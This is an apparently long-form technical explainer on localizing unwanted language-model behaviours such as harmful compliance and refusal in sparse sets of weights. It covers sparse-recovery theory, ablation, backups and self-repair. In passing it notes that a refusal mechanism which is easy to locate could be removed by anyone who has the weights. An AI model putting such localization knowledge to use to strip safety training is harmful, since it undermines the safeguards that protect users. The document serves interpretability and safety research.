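# When Unwanted Model Behavior Can Be Localized in a Sparse Set of Parameters

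## What it means for a behavior to sit in few parameters

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its abilities depend mostly on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, learned during training. Localization research tries to find which parameters a particular behavior depends on. The behavior may be harmless, such as adding two numbers, or one that developers want to remove, such as writing malware on request.

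In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "skill localization" and remarked that one would expect skills to be spread throughout a network. But in the later *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace the writing of harmful answers to as little as 0.0005% of a model's weights. How informative such a figure is depends on what exactly the researchers were looking for and how they checked that they had found it.

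### Weights, layers, heads and neurons

One example is the model with 8 billion weights that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers at each token's position, and each of its 32 layers in turn reads these numbers and adds to their values. These temporary numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

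Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part has 32 heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares them to routers. The MLP works on each position separately and processes the information the heads have copied there. An MLP neuron is one of the intermediate values in that calculation, and this model has 14,336 per layer.

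Each layer's weights are stored in rectangular tables, or matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. A head's query matrix, which helps determine the positions the head draws on, has *d* rows and *d*ₕ columns in the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Here that means 4,096 by 128, or about half a million weights, and the head's output matrix has the same number. An MLP neuron is much smaller, with one row or column in each of the three MLP matrices, for a total of 12,288 weights.

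These sizes matter because studies count in different units, and a percentage of neurons can't be compared with a percentage of weights without converting one to the other. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) picks out the 0.1% of MLP neurons that matter most for a task. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, that would be about 459 neurons, with 5.6 million weights in total.

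Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a prompt and a response it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response:

loss = −log *p*(response | prompt)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.36 and a loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, of 1.02. If setting one weight to zero lowers the probability to 0.09, the loss rises to 2.41, so that weight was helping to produce the reply. An importance score estimates this kind of change for each weight, which avoids having to zero billions of weights one at a time.

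Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples, chosen, for instance, to teach the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The fine-tuned weights are therefore the pretrained weights plus a change, so "few weights" can refer either to the weights a behavior depends on, most of which may date from pretraining, or to the weights that fine-tuning had to change. A small change can alter how the model uses many of its existing weights.

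### Sparse, compact, low-rank, diffuse

A behavior is *sparse* if it depends on a small share of the model's weights, wherever they lie. For example, a behavior that depends on 40,000 weights scattered over every layer of the 8-billion-weight model is sparse, because those weights are 0.0005% of the total. Panigrahi and colleagues represent such a set with a mask γ, a list with one entry per weight, where 1 marks a weight in the set and 0 marks a weight outside it. The set is sparse if ‖γ‖₀, the number of nonzero entries, is tiny compared with the length of the list.

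A set of weights is *compact* if the weights lie close together in the network, for example within a few neighboring layers. The scattered set is not compact, since it has about 1,250 weights in each of the 32 layers. If its 40,000 weights were instead inside four MLP neurons of a single layer, where they would fit, the set would be both sparse and compact. Eight neighboring layers of this model are compact but not sparse, since they hold about 1.7 billion weights.

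Convention determines how close together the parameters must be. Orgad and colleagues decide in advance that a place in this sense can span at most a quarter of the model's layers, all consecutive. Elsewhere in the same paper, they use "compact" more loosely, for a set of weights that is small but not necessarily close together.

*Low-rank* describes a whole matrix, most often the matrix of changes that fine-tuning has made. A matrix of rank one is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Adding such a matrix to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can change all 16.8 million entries, although 8,192 numbers describe the change completely. By contrast, a matrix of the same size with ones down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 4,096 nonzero entries, about 0.02%, but it has the highest possible rank, so a few directions cannot summarize it.

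Some matrices are both sparse and low-rank, such as one with a single nonzero entry, and many are neither. Others are the sum of a sparse part and a low-rank part. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) derives conditions under which the two parts can be recovered from their sum alone. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) notes that if one part is both sparse and low-rank, the sum doesn't determine which part it belongs to. It therefore assumes that the low-rank part is not sparse and that the nonzero entries of the sparse part are at random positions.

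A *diffuse* behavior is spread over many weights, each contributing a little. Diffuse is the opposite of sparse, but people easily confuse it with "not compact". If deleting the 40,000 scattered weights stops the behavior, the behavior is not diffuse. Deleting the 40,000 most important weights for a diffuse behavior would barely weaken it, and so would deleting the next 40,000. A diffuse behavior can still be low-rank. A rank-one change that touches every entry of a matrix is diffuse when counted in weights, but anyone who knows the column and row whose product it is can subtract it.

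### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A set of weights is *necessary* for a behavior if the behavior fails without it. It is *sufficient* if it is enough to produce the behavior, and *specific* if other abilities do not depend on it.

Showing that a set of weights is necessary for a behavior is informative only when the set is small and specific. Deleting all 8 billion weights stops any behavior, so the full model is a "necessary set" for everything it does. Even for a small set, the count is an upper limit on how many weights the behavior depends on, because some of the deleted weights may not have contributed to it. Identifying exactly which weights matter is a harder problem, known as support recovery.

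Necessity and sufficiency can also occur separately, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with two imaginary circuits. The paper is about activations, but the same logic applies to weights. If an output needs both A and B, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either A or B can produce the output alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing just one has no effect. A researcher who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the behavior has no particular location, when it has two. A failed removal is therefore weak evidence that a behavior is diffuse, unless the researcher has also removed likely backups together.

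Researchers rely on three main kinds of evidence, and they bear on different parts of this.

Removing weights tests whether they are necessary for the behavior. Pruning permanently sets chosen individual weights to zero, while ablation switches off a whole component, such as an attention head, usually by setting its output to zero. If the researcher also measures unrelated abilities, the same experiment tests whether the effect is specific to that behavior. Han and colleagues do this by disabling the neurons behind each of 46 tasks in turn and measuring accuracy on the other 45.

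Removing weights can't show that they are sufficient for a behavior. Orgad and colleagues say their pruning shows "necessity but not sufficiency", since a model with only the critical weights could not produce text at all. Some of the damage may also come from the method of removal. Zero is not a neutral value for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, and forcing it on a component can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. One safeguard is to delete a random set of the same size and see whether that does the same harm. Papers sometimes call this a test of specificity too, but it tests whether the choice of weights matters, not whether other abilities survive.

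To test whether changing a few weights is sufficient to produce a new behavior, a researcher can freeze the rest of the model, train only those weights and see whether the behavior appears. If it does, changing those weights is sufficient, given what the frozen weights already do. This does not show that ordinary fine-tuning would have used the same weights, and many other sets might have worked too.

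Panigrahi and colleagues wanted to know where a skill sits after ordinary fine-tuning, so they use a stricter procedure, which they call grafting. They fine-tune the whole model first. Then they copy the new values of a few weights into the original model and leave all others as they were:

grafted weights = γ ⊙ (fine-tuned weights) + (1 − γ) ⊙ (original weights)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask γ determines which of the two models supplies each weight's value. If the grafted model performs the task about as well as the fully fine-tuned one, the copied values are sufficient for that performance, since there was no further training that could explain it.

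Editing chosen parameters tests whether changing them can control the behavior. For example, a researcher might alter one matrix in one layer so that the model places the Colosseum in Paris, then check that it still places the Louvre in Paris and the Kremlin in Moscow. The edit shows that changing this matrix is enough to change the answer, and the checks on other facts test whether the effect is specific. Neither shows that the original fact was stored in the matrix, because an edit can also change the answer by interfering with how the model retrieves a fact stored elsewhere. To count as evidence about storage, the edit should at least work better than equally large edits to other parameters.

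All of these results hold for the prompts that the researchers tried. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. An intervention that changes how often a model refuses supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against a new jailbreak, meaning a trick for getting around a model's safety training. Evidence from reading the network without intervening is weaker still. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer's activations, that layer contains the information, but the model may not be using it.

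### What researchers try to locate

A model asked how to poison someone may know the relevant *facts*, such as which substances are toxic, and has *skills*, such as writing a procedure in numbered steps. It may recognize that the request is harmful. It may decline (*refusal*) or give a usable answer (*harmful compliance*). Another kind of target is a *tendency added by later training*. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

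A result about localizing knowledge may not hold for skills or for refusal, because these differ in how much they share with the rest of the model. Facts about a poison are also useful to a pharmacology student, and the network may store them in weights that it uses for much else (called superposition). *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes skills that depend on each other hierarchically, so removing a basic skill will probably also remove the skills that depend on it. Compliance and refusal seem more like decisions about what to do with knowledge, so in principle a small mechanism could control them across many subjects while the knowledge stays in place. This possibility is a reason to look for such a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

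Behaviors also differ in origin. Facts and basic skills come mostly from pretraining, while refusal comes largely from later safety training. When fine-tuning adds a tendency, researchers can subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it and study the change directly. They normally can't do this for a fact or skill learned in pretraining, because there is no earlier version of the model that lacks only that fact or skill.

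Harmful compliance can fall because the model has lost the ability to write the harmful answer or because it now refuses more often, and an ordinary prompt doesn't distinguish the two. Orgad and colleagues therefore also test their models with refusal disabled, and they treat generating harmful content, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting harm as four separate capabilities. Even a test of a single fact needs this care, because a prompt about the Colosseum involves the English language, a landmark and the idea of a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing this prompt with one about the Louvre identifies the parts of the network that handle the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian identifies those that handle the language.

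### What hangs on the answer

A behavior is *separable* if developers can remove it with little damage to other abilities. If it is also sparse, they can remove it by setting a small number of weights to zero, which requires no further training. A list of 40,000 weight positions takes up less than 200 kilobytes, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for the model at two bytes per weight. If the behavior is diffuse, zeroing enough weights to stop it would also remove weights that other abilities need. The developer would have to retrain the model, or leave the behavior in place and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

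A behavior can be sparse without being separable, since the few weights that produce it may also serve other purposes. Separability can also be a drawback, because if refusal is easy to remove, anyone who can download the weights can remove it. And if a deletion stops harmful compliance but leaves the underlying facts and skills intact, a little further training could bring the behavior back, which is known as relearning.

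Any such deletion first requires finding the weights. Trial and error will not find them, because the number of possible sets of 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model has about 229,000 digits.

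## What sparse recovery theorems guarantee, and on what conditions

Trying every possible set of weights is hopeless, but a branch of mathematics called sparse recovery, or compressed sensing, shows that it can be unnecessary. Mathematicians developed the theory largely in the 2000s, for problems such as reconstructing a medical image from an incomplete scan. The standard model is

y = Ax + e

Here x is an unknown list of N numbers, only k of which are nonzero, and the positions of those k entries are its support. The list y contains M measurements, where M is much smaller than N. The known matrix A has M rows and N columns, and e is noise.

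A localization problem takes this form when each entry of x is the effect of disabling one component of a network. Each row of A records which components a researcher disables together in one experiment, and the matching entry of y is the resulting change in behavior. This formulation requires the effects of separate components to add up. Researchers have run this kind of search on attention heads.

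### Why minimizing absolute values gives sparse answers

With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many lists x fit the data. The obvious choice is the one with the fewest nonzero entries. Kazemipour (2017) notes in *Compressed Sensing Beyond the I.I.D. and Static Domains* that, without noise, 2k suitable measurements are enough in principle to single out x. But finding the sparsest fit is NP-hard, so most computer scientists think no efficient general method exists.

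Basis pursuit replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, written ‖x‖₁, and picks the exact fit that makes this sum smallest. That is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. When there is noise, the usual method is the Lasso, which trades off fit against the same sum:

minimize (1/2M) ‖y − Ax‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and a larger λ pushes more entries to zero.

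Suppose a single measurement gives x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), which has two nonzero entries. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1), which has one. Minimizing the sum of squares does little to push small entries to zero, because reducing an entry from 0.1 to zero lowers that sum by only 0.01, while it lowers the sum of absolute values by 0.1.

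However, (2, 0) also fits the measurement and is just as sparse. If it were the true x, basis pursuit would return the wrong answer. So guaranteed recovery requires a condition on A as well as a sparse x.

The exact condition concerns the nonzero lists z with Az = 0, which can be added to x without changing the measurements. *Damping Noise-Folding and Enhanced Support Recovery in Compressed Sensing* (Artina, Fornasier and Peter, 2018) defines it as the null space property, which holds if, for every such z and any k positions, the absolute values of the entries of z at those positions add up to less than the absolute values of its other entries. Adding z to a k-sparse x then increases the absolute sum outside the support of x (the positions where x is nonzero) by more than it can reduce the absolute sum on the support, so x has the smallest absolute sum of all the lists that fit the measurements.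 In the example, z = (2, −1), and the property fails at the first position because 2 is greater than 1.

### The restricted isometry property

The null space property is hard to verify, so theorists often work with a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property (RIP). A matrix has this property of order s, with constant δₛ, if

(1 − δₛ)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Ax‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖₂²

for every x with at most s nonzero entries. If δₛ is 0.1, multiplying by A changes the squared length of such a list by at most 10%. Order 2k is the natural one for recovering k entries, because two k-sparse lists can differ in up to 2k places. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two of them give the same measurements.

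Efficient recovery needs a little more. The best-known theorem comes from Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*. Suppose δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and the noise e has length at most ε. Let x̂ be the list with the smallest absolute sum among those that fit y to within ε. Then, in the form that Kazemipour gives,

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₀ σₖ(x)₁/√k + C₁ε

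where C₀ and C₁ are constants and σₖ(x)₁ is the absolute sum of all entries of x except the k largest. If x is exactly k-sparse, the first term is zero, and without noise the recovery is perfect. The bound holds for every x at once.

*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candès, Romberg and Tao, 2005) proved an earlier theorem with a more cumbersome condition, δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2. Its proof shows why the method works. The error is h = x̂ − x. Both x̂ and x fit the data to within ε, so Ah has length at most 2ε. Since x̂ has an absolute sum no larger than that of x, the part of h off the support can't have a larger absolute sum than the part on it. This makes h nearly sparse, so the isometry property applies and h can't be much longer than Ah. For exactly sparse x and δ₄ₖ = 1/5, the error is at most 8.82ε. Even someone who knew the support in advance would have an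 error of about ε, so not knowing it increases the error by at most a constant factor.

Later work relaxed the condition, but it can't be relaxed much further. In *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants*, Cai, Wang and Xu prove that δₖ < 0.307 (of order k) is sufficient. They also construct a matrix with δₖ < 0.5 for which certain k-sparse lists cannot be recovered.

### What happens when x is diffuse

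The term σₖ(x)₁/√k measures how far x is from being sparse. Suppose N = 1,024, k = 5, and x has length 1. If five entries are about 0.447 and the other 1,019 are 0.0001 each, σ₅(x)₁ is 0.10 and the term is 0.046. If instead all 1,024 entries are 1/32, σ₅(x)₁ is 31.8 and the term is 14.2. In that case the theorem's error bound is many times the length of x, while estimating x as all zeros would give an error of only 1.

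Basis pursuit returns a sparse-looking x̂ even in the diffuse case, because a linear program of this kind has a solution with no more nonzero entries than there are measurements. With 69 measurements, at least 955 of the 1,024 entries of that solution are zero, though every one should be 1/32. Its error is therefore at least 0.97, even though it fits all 69 measurements exactly. Since a sparse output is not evidence of a sparse x, a better check is to hold back some measurements and see whether x̂ predicts them. If the held-back rows of A are random and independent of the rest, the typical prediction error reflects the true error in x̂.

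A sharper bound would not help in the diffuse case. *Instance Optimal Sparse Recovery from Nonlinear Observations* (Chen and Maleki, 2026) describes one that uses the length of the neglected entries instead of their absolute sum. No method can achieve this bound for all x at once unless M is comparable to N, but basis pursuit achieves it with high probability for any one x fixed before A is drawn at random. In the diffuse example, the sharper bound replaces 14.2 with 0.998, which is still almost the whole length of x.

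### How many measurements it takes

Random matrices satisfy the isometry property with few rows. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian random numbers, suitably scaled, the property holds with high probability once the number of rows M exceeds a constant times k ln(N/k).

The logarithm comes from counting supports. *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) starts from the fact that a random matrix nearly preserves the length of any one list, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as M grows. It then extends this result to all sparse lists by covering them with a finite collection of test lists. The number of test lists grows with the number of possible supports, so M only has to grow with the logarithm of that number. Even when the number of possible supports has 229,000 digits, the required number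 of measurements is on the order of hundreds of thousands.

The 8-billion-weight Llama model has 1,024 attention heads, so a search for five important ones has N = 1,024 and k = 5, and k ln(N/k) is about 27. A search for 40,000 important weights in the same model has N = 8 billion and k = 40,000, and k ln(N/k) is about 490,000. These figures leave out the constant in front, which can be well above 1, so they show how the requirement grows but not its actual size.

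Experiments suggest that the constant is modest in practice. In *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation*, Pfander, Rauhut and Tanner (2008) tested basis pursuit on a structured family of matrices with M² columns and found that it succeeded for k up to about M/(2 ln M). By that rule, M = 36 measurements are enough to find five nonzero entries among roughly 1,300.

Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis (2020) note in *Truncated Linear Regression in High Dimensions* that when there is noise, any method needs at least on the order of k ln N measurements. With Gaussian measurements and noise of fixed size, the error then falls in proportion to √(k ln N / M), so halving it takes four times as many measurements.

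### Estimating x closely is not the same as finding its support

None of these bounds guarantees that x̂ has nonzero entries in the right places. An estimate can be very close to x and still miss a small but real entry, or include dozens of tiny false ones. Such errors may be harmless to someone who only wants to predict the effect of disabling components, but they misidentify which weights a behavior depends on.

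Bounding the estimation error and recovering the support call for different conditions. To bound the error, statisticians often use the restricted eigenvalue condition, a weaker relative of the isometry property. But support recovery depends on how columns inside the support interact with columns outside it, and *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers* (2026) points out that the restricted eigenvalue condition alone does not control this interaction.

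Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out when the Lasso finds the right support, with the right signs. The main requirement is the incoherence condition, also called the irrepresentable condition. Write A_S for the columns in the support. For every column a outside the support, the entries of

aᵀA_S (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹

must have absolute values that add up to at most 1 − γ, for some γ > 0. These entries are the coefficients one would get by approximating the outside column as well as possible with the columns in the support. So the condition means that no irrelevant column may be too easy to imitate with relevant ones.

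Suppose the support has two perpendicular columns, a₁ and a₂, and a third column outside the support equals 0.6a₁ + 0.6a₂ plus something perpendicular to both. All three have length 1. The third column is not very close to either a₁ or a₂, but its coefficients add up to 1.2. If the true signal is a₁ + a₂, the third column matches the signal better than a₁ or a₂ does alone, so the Lasso selects the third column first. No choice of λ then yields the correct support, even without noise.

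The nonzero entries also have to be large enough to detect above the noise. With noise of standard deviation 1 and entries of A of typical size 1, the smallest nonzero entry of x must be well above √(ln(N−k)/M). For the five heads and 69 measurements, this quantity is about 0.32. The method can easily miss a real effect smaller than that, so a head that isn't selected may still have an effect.

For a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the incoherence condition holds with high probability once there are enough rows, and Wainwright found exactly how many the Lasso needs in the limit of large problems:

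M ≈ 2k ln(N−k) + k + 1

Above this threshold, the probability of recovering the support tends to one as the problem grows, provided the nonzero entries are large enough and λ is well chosen. Below it, the probability tends to zero. In Wainwright's simulations, with N = 128, 256 and 512 and 200 trials per setting, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted threshold.

For the five heads, 2k ln(N−k) is about 69, and the extra k + 1 brings the total to 75 experiments. For the 40,000 weights, the main term is about 1.8 million and the total is 1.86 million. That is about 4,000 times fewer experiments than testing each weight separately, but the matrix A would still have about 15 quadrillion entries. The approach is practical for heads but, in this direct form, not for individual weights.

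The threshold also gives a sense of how sparse x has to be. If 102 of the 1,024 heads mattered, about a tenth, the threshold would be roughly 1,500 measurements, more than the 1,024 needed to test the heads one at a time.

Researchers may prefer to disturb only a few components in each experiment. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) shows that the same threshold can hold even when each row of A is mostly zeros, with the share of nonzero entries shrinking as the problem grows. The rows can't be reduced to one component each, because M rows would then leave N − M components untested.

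Small effects elsewhere in the network also make recovery harder. If every entry of x carries a little random noise, each measurement includes noise from all the components involved. Artina and colleagues call this noise folding and note that it multiplies the noise variance by N/M. At Wainwright's thresholds, this factor is about 14 for the heads and 4,300 for the weights. They also show that minimizing the sum of absolute values easily fails to identify the large entries once the combined size of the small ones approaches the size of the large ones.

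### Why similar columns cannot be told apart

Suppose the columns for two components, both of length 1, have an inner product of 0.99, as can happen when the researcher nearly always disables the two components together. One hypothesis is that only the first component matters, so x = (1, 0). The other is that only the second does, so x = (0, 1). These two values of x are 1.41 apart, but the measurements they predict are only 0.14 apart. Noise of length 0.07 is enough to produce data that fit both hypotheses equally well.

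If the two columns are identical, the coefficient vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all predict the same measurements and have the same absolute sum. The data can't distinguish them, so if an algorithm returns only one, the selection is arbitrary. Repeating the same experiments doesn't help. The researcher has to either run new ones that disable one component without the other or report the pair as a single unit.

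Coherence, written μ, measures this problem. It is the largest absolute inner product between any two columns when all columns have length 1. Pfander and colleagues cite a theorem that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x if (2k − 1)μ < 1. Coherence is easy to compute, but the guarantee is weak. For k = 5 it requires μ below 0.11. For k = 40,000 it requires μ below about 0.0000125. The Welch bound, a lower limit on coherence, implies that a matrix with 8 billion columns needs at least about 3.6 billion rows to have coherence that low.

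### Checking a given matrix

Coherence can also show that the condition in Candès's theorem fails. It equals δ₂, which is never larger than δ₂ₖ, so one pair of columns with an inner product above 0.414 violates the condition. Recovery may still succeed for a particular x, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Confirming that the condition holds is much harder. The definition covers every set of 2k columns, and even for five heads there are about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten columns. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that deciding whether a matrix has the property is NP-hard. They showed that a fast test for it could also be used to quickly determine whether a matrix has k linearly dependent columns, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

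That result covers the worst case, and most matrices might have been easier. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) therefore considers a more modest goal, a test that approves most random matrices but never one that lacks the restricted isometry property. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020) gives strong evidence that this is hard too. When the order s is well above √M, such a test takes time of about N^(s²/M), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For the 40,000 weights, with s = 80,000 and M = 1.86 million, the exponent would be around 3,400. The result depends on a conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats a certain class of polynomial tests on problems of this kind. An existing algorithm already achieves the predicted time, so the estimate can't be far too low.

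Another option is to build a matrix whose structure guarantees the property. For years, such constructions worked only up to a sparsity of about √M, where M is the number of rows; the best exponent exceeded one half by less than a ten-millionth. In November 2026, *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))* (Kümmerle and Mixon, 2026) raised the exponent to two thirds by allowing some columns to be fairly similar, which earlier designs had avoided. With 1.86 million rows, this raises the sparsity from about 1,400 to about 15,000, ignoring lower-order factors. Random matrices still do better, with an exponent of 1.

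A researcher who chooses A at random can rely on the high probability that it has the isometry property and doesn't need to verify it. Verification becomes a problem when A comes from the system under study. *Nonlinear Iterative Hard Thresholding for Inverse Scattering* (2019) describes this problem in physics, where the positions of sources and detectors fix the matrix and the isometry property is usually hard to verify by analysis or computation. The same problem arises if the columns of A come from a network's activations or gradients.

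### When the measurements are not linear

The output of a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so the theorems above don't apply to it directly. One extension replaces the squared error with a general loss L. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) identifies a property called restricted strong convexity as the main requirement on the loss. In a simple form, it says that for every sparse or nearly sparse change Δ,

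L(x + Δ) ≥ L(x) + ⟨∇L(x), Δ⟩ + κ‖Δ‖₂²

for some κ > 0. The first two terms on the right are the straight-line prediction of the loss from its slope at x, and the last term requires the loss to curve upward from that line. For the linear model with loss ½‖y − Ax‖₂², the curvature is ½‖AΔ‖₂², so this is the lower half of the isometry property. Two nearly identical columns violate it, because shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the loss.

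This kind of result, like the isometry theorems, bounds the estimation error. Finding the support still takes something like the incoherence condition.

Iterative hard thresholding is another approach, which Blumensath and Davies (2008) analyze in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*. It starts from a guess and repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Hₖ(xₜ + ηAᵀ(y − Axₜ))

The part in parentheses moves the guess a little in the direction that reduces the error, and η sets the step size. Hₖ then keeps the k entries largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, Hₖ turns (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05) into (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). If the isometry property holds, the procedure has error guarantees similar to those for basis pursuit.

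Blumensath extended iterative hard thresholding to measurements y = Φ(x) + e, where Φ is a nonlinear function. At each step, the algorithm replaces Φ with a linear approximation around the current guess. *Compressed Sensing with Nonlinear Observations and Related Nonlinear Optimisation Problems* (2012) proves that this works if the matrices of those approximations satisfy the isometry property and the approximation errors stay small. The second condition may fail when a component is switched off altogether, because a linear approximation that is accurate for small changes to the component may be poor for a change that large.

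How many extra readings nonlinearity requires depends on its form, and some forms require almost none. For example, Daskalakis and colleagues show that when an instrument discards every reading outside some range, on the order of k ln N readings are still enough as long as a constant fraction survive.

Efficient recovery takes many more measurements in sparse phase retrieval, where the researcher sees the absolute values of the entries of Ax but not their signs. Chen and Maleki give the first efficient algorithm for this problem whose error bound also covers x that are only approximately sparse. It needs on the order of k³ measurements to work for all x at once, or k² for one fixed x, again leaving out logarithmic factors. For k = 5 these are 125 and 25. For k = 40,000, k³ is 64 trillion, or 8,000 times the number of weights in the model. About k ln(N/k) measurements would contain enough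 information, but the only known method that needs so few requires solving an optimization problem that is intractable in general.

A researcher who sees only the signs of the measurements cannot recover x exactly, even if x is perfectly sparse. The overall scale of x is lost, and the best achievable error in its direction shrinks roughly in proportion to k/M. Chen and Maleki's guarantees for both problems assume that A is a random Gaussian matrix and that the form of the nonlinearity is known in advance.

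## Where neural networks depart from those conditions

Trained language models can violate four assumptions of the recovery theorems. The theorems assume that the effects of separate components add up, that the behavior is sparse in the coordinates the researcher searches, that only one sparse answer fits the data, and that each measurement combines many components in a known way.

### Two components that can each do the job

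In the earlier case where either of two components, A or B, can produce a behavior alone, switching off one has no effect, but switching off both ends the behavior. The individual effects are both zero, so adding them would wrongly predict that switching off both has no effect.

Ablating components at random does pick up something. Let a be 1 in experiments where A is off and 0 otherwise, and define b in the same way for B. The strength of the behavior is then 1 − ab. If the researcher switches off each component independently with probability p, it helps to rewrite this as

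1 − ab = 1 + p² − pa − pb − (a − p)(b − p)

The last term is uncorrelated with a and with b, so a linear regression treats it as noise and gives each component an effect of −p.

That number depends on the experimenter's choice of p as well as on the network. At p = 0.1, each component seems to have an effect of −0.1, and the regression explains only 18% of the variation in the results. It predicts that 81% of the behavior will survive the loss of both components, but none does. At p = 0.5, each effect is −0.5, but it would also be −0.5 if the behavior needed both A and B, so the regression can't distinguish backups from components that are both required. With three interchangeable components, each effect is −p², or −0.01 at p = 0.1, which is easy to miss. Raising p makes backups easier to detect, but p = 0.5 means disabling about 512 of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-weight Llama at once,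 which probably leaves little of the model's normal behavior intact.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) use random ablations of this kind to search for important attention heads. They state the additivity assumption and treat interactions between heads as noise, arguing that additive effects dominate for the few heads that matter to a task.

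Backups exist in real models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for them in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They studied circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task. In their main task, called indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John go to a store and that John gives a drink to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary".

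Ordinary ablation finds connections that the behavior requires. To find interchangeable ones, Chen and colleagues also ran the model on an altered sentence that spoils the answer, then restored connections from the original run. Restoring either of two interchangeable connections can bring back the answer on its own. Cutting one connection from an interchangeable group barely changed the output, whereas in groups where every connection was required, cutting one did about as much harm as cutting two. The interchangeable connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

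### Self-repair

Other parts of a network can also change what they contribute after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and tracked the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

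Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect, self-repair, for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller overall, so normalization magnifies what remains.

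Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They turned this signal down in steps, through zero to its full opposite, and measured how much other components contributed at each step. Of 81 components later in the network, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those, which the paper calls counterweights, worked against the signal. Counterweights oppose the signal even in the undamaged model, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

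When one component's contribution depends on another's signal, the two interact, so their effects are not additive even if the dependence is a straight line. One counterweight in Google's Gemma model lowered the margin of the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but raised it by 3.9 after the researchers weakened and reversed the main signal. A component like this has no single effect that a regression could recover. The evidence for the straight line comes from one true/false task and from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and it covers only signal strengths within the normal range.

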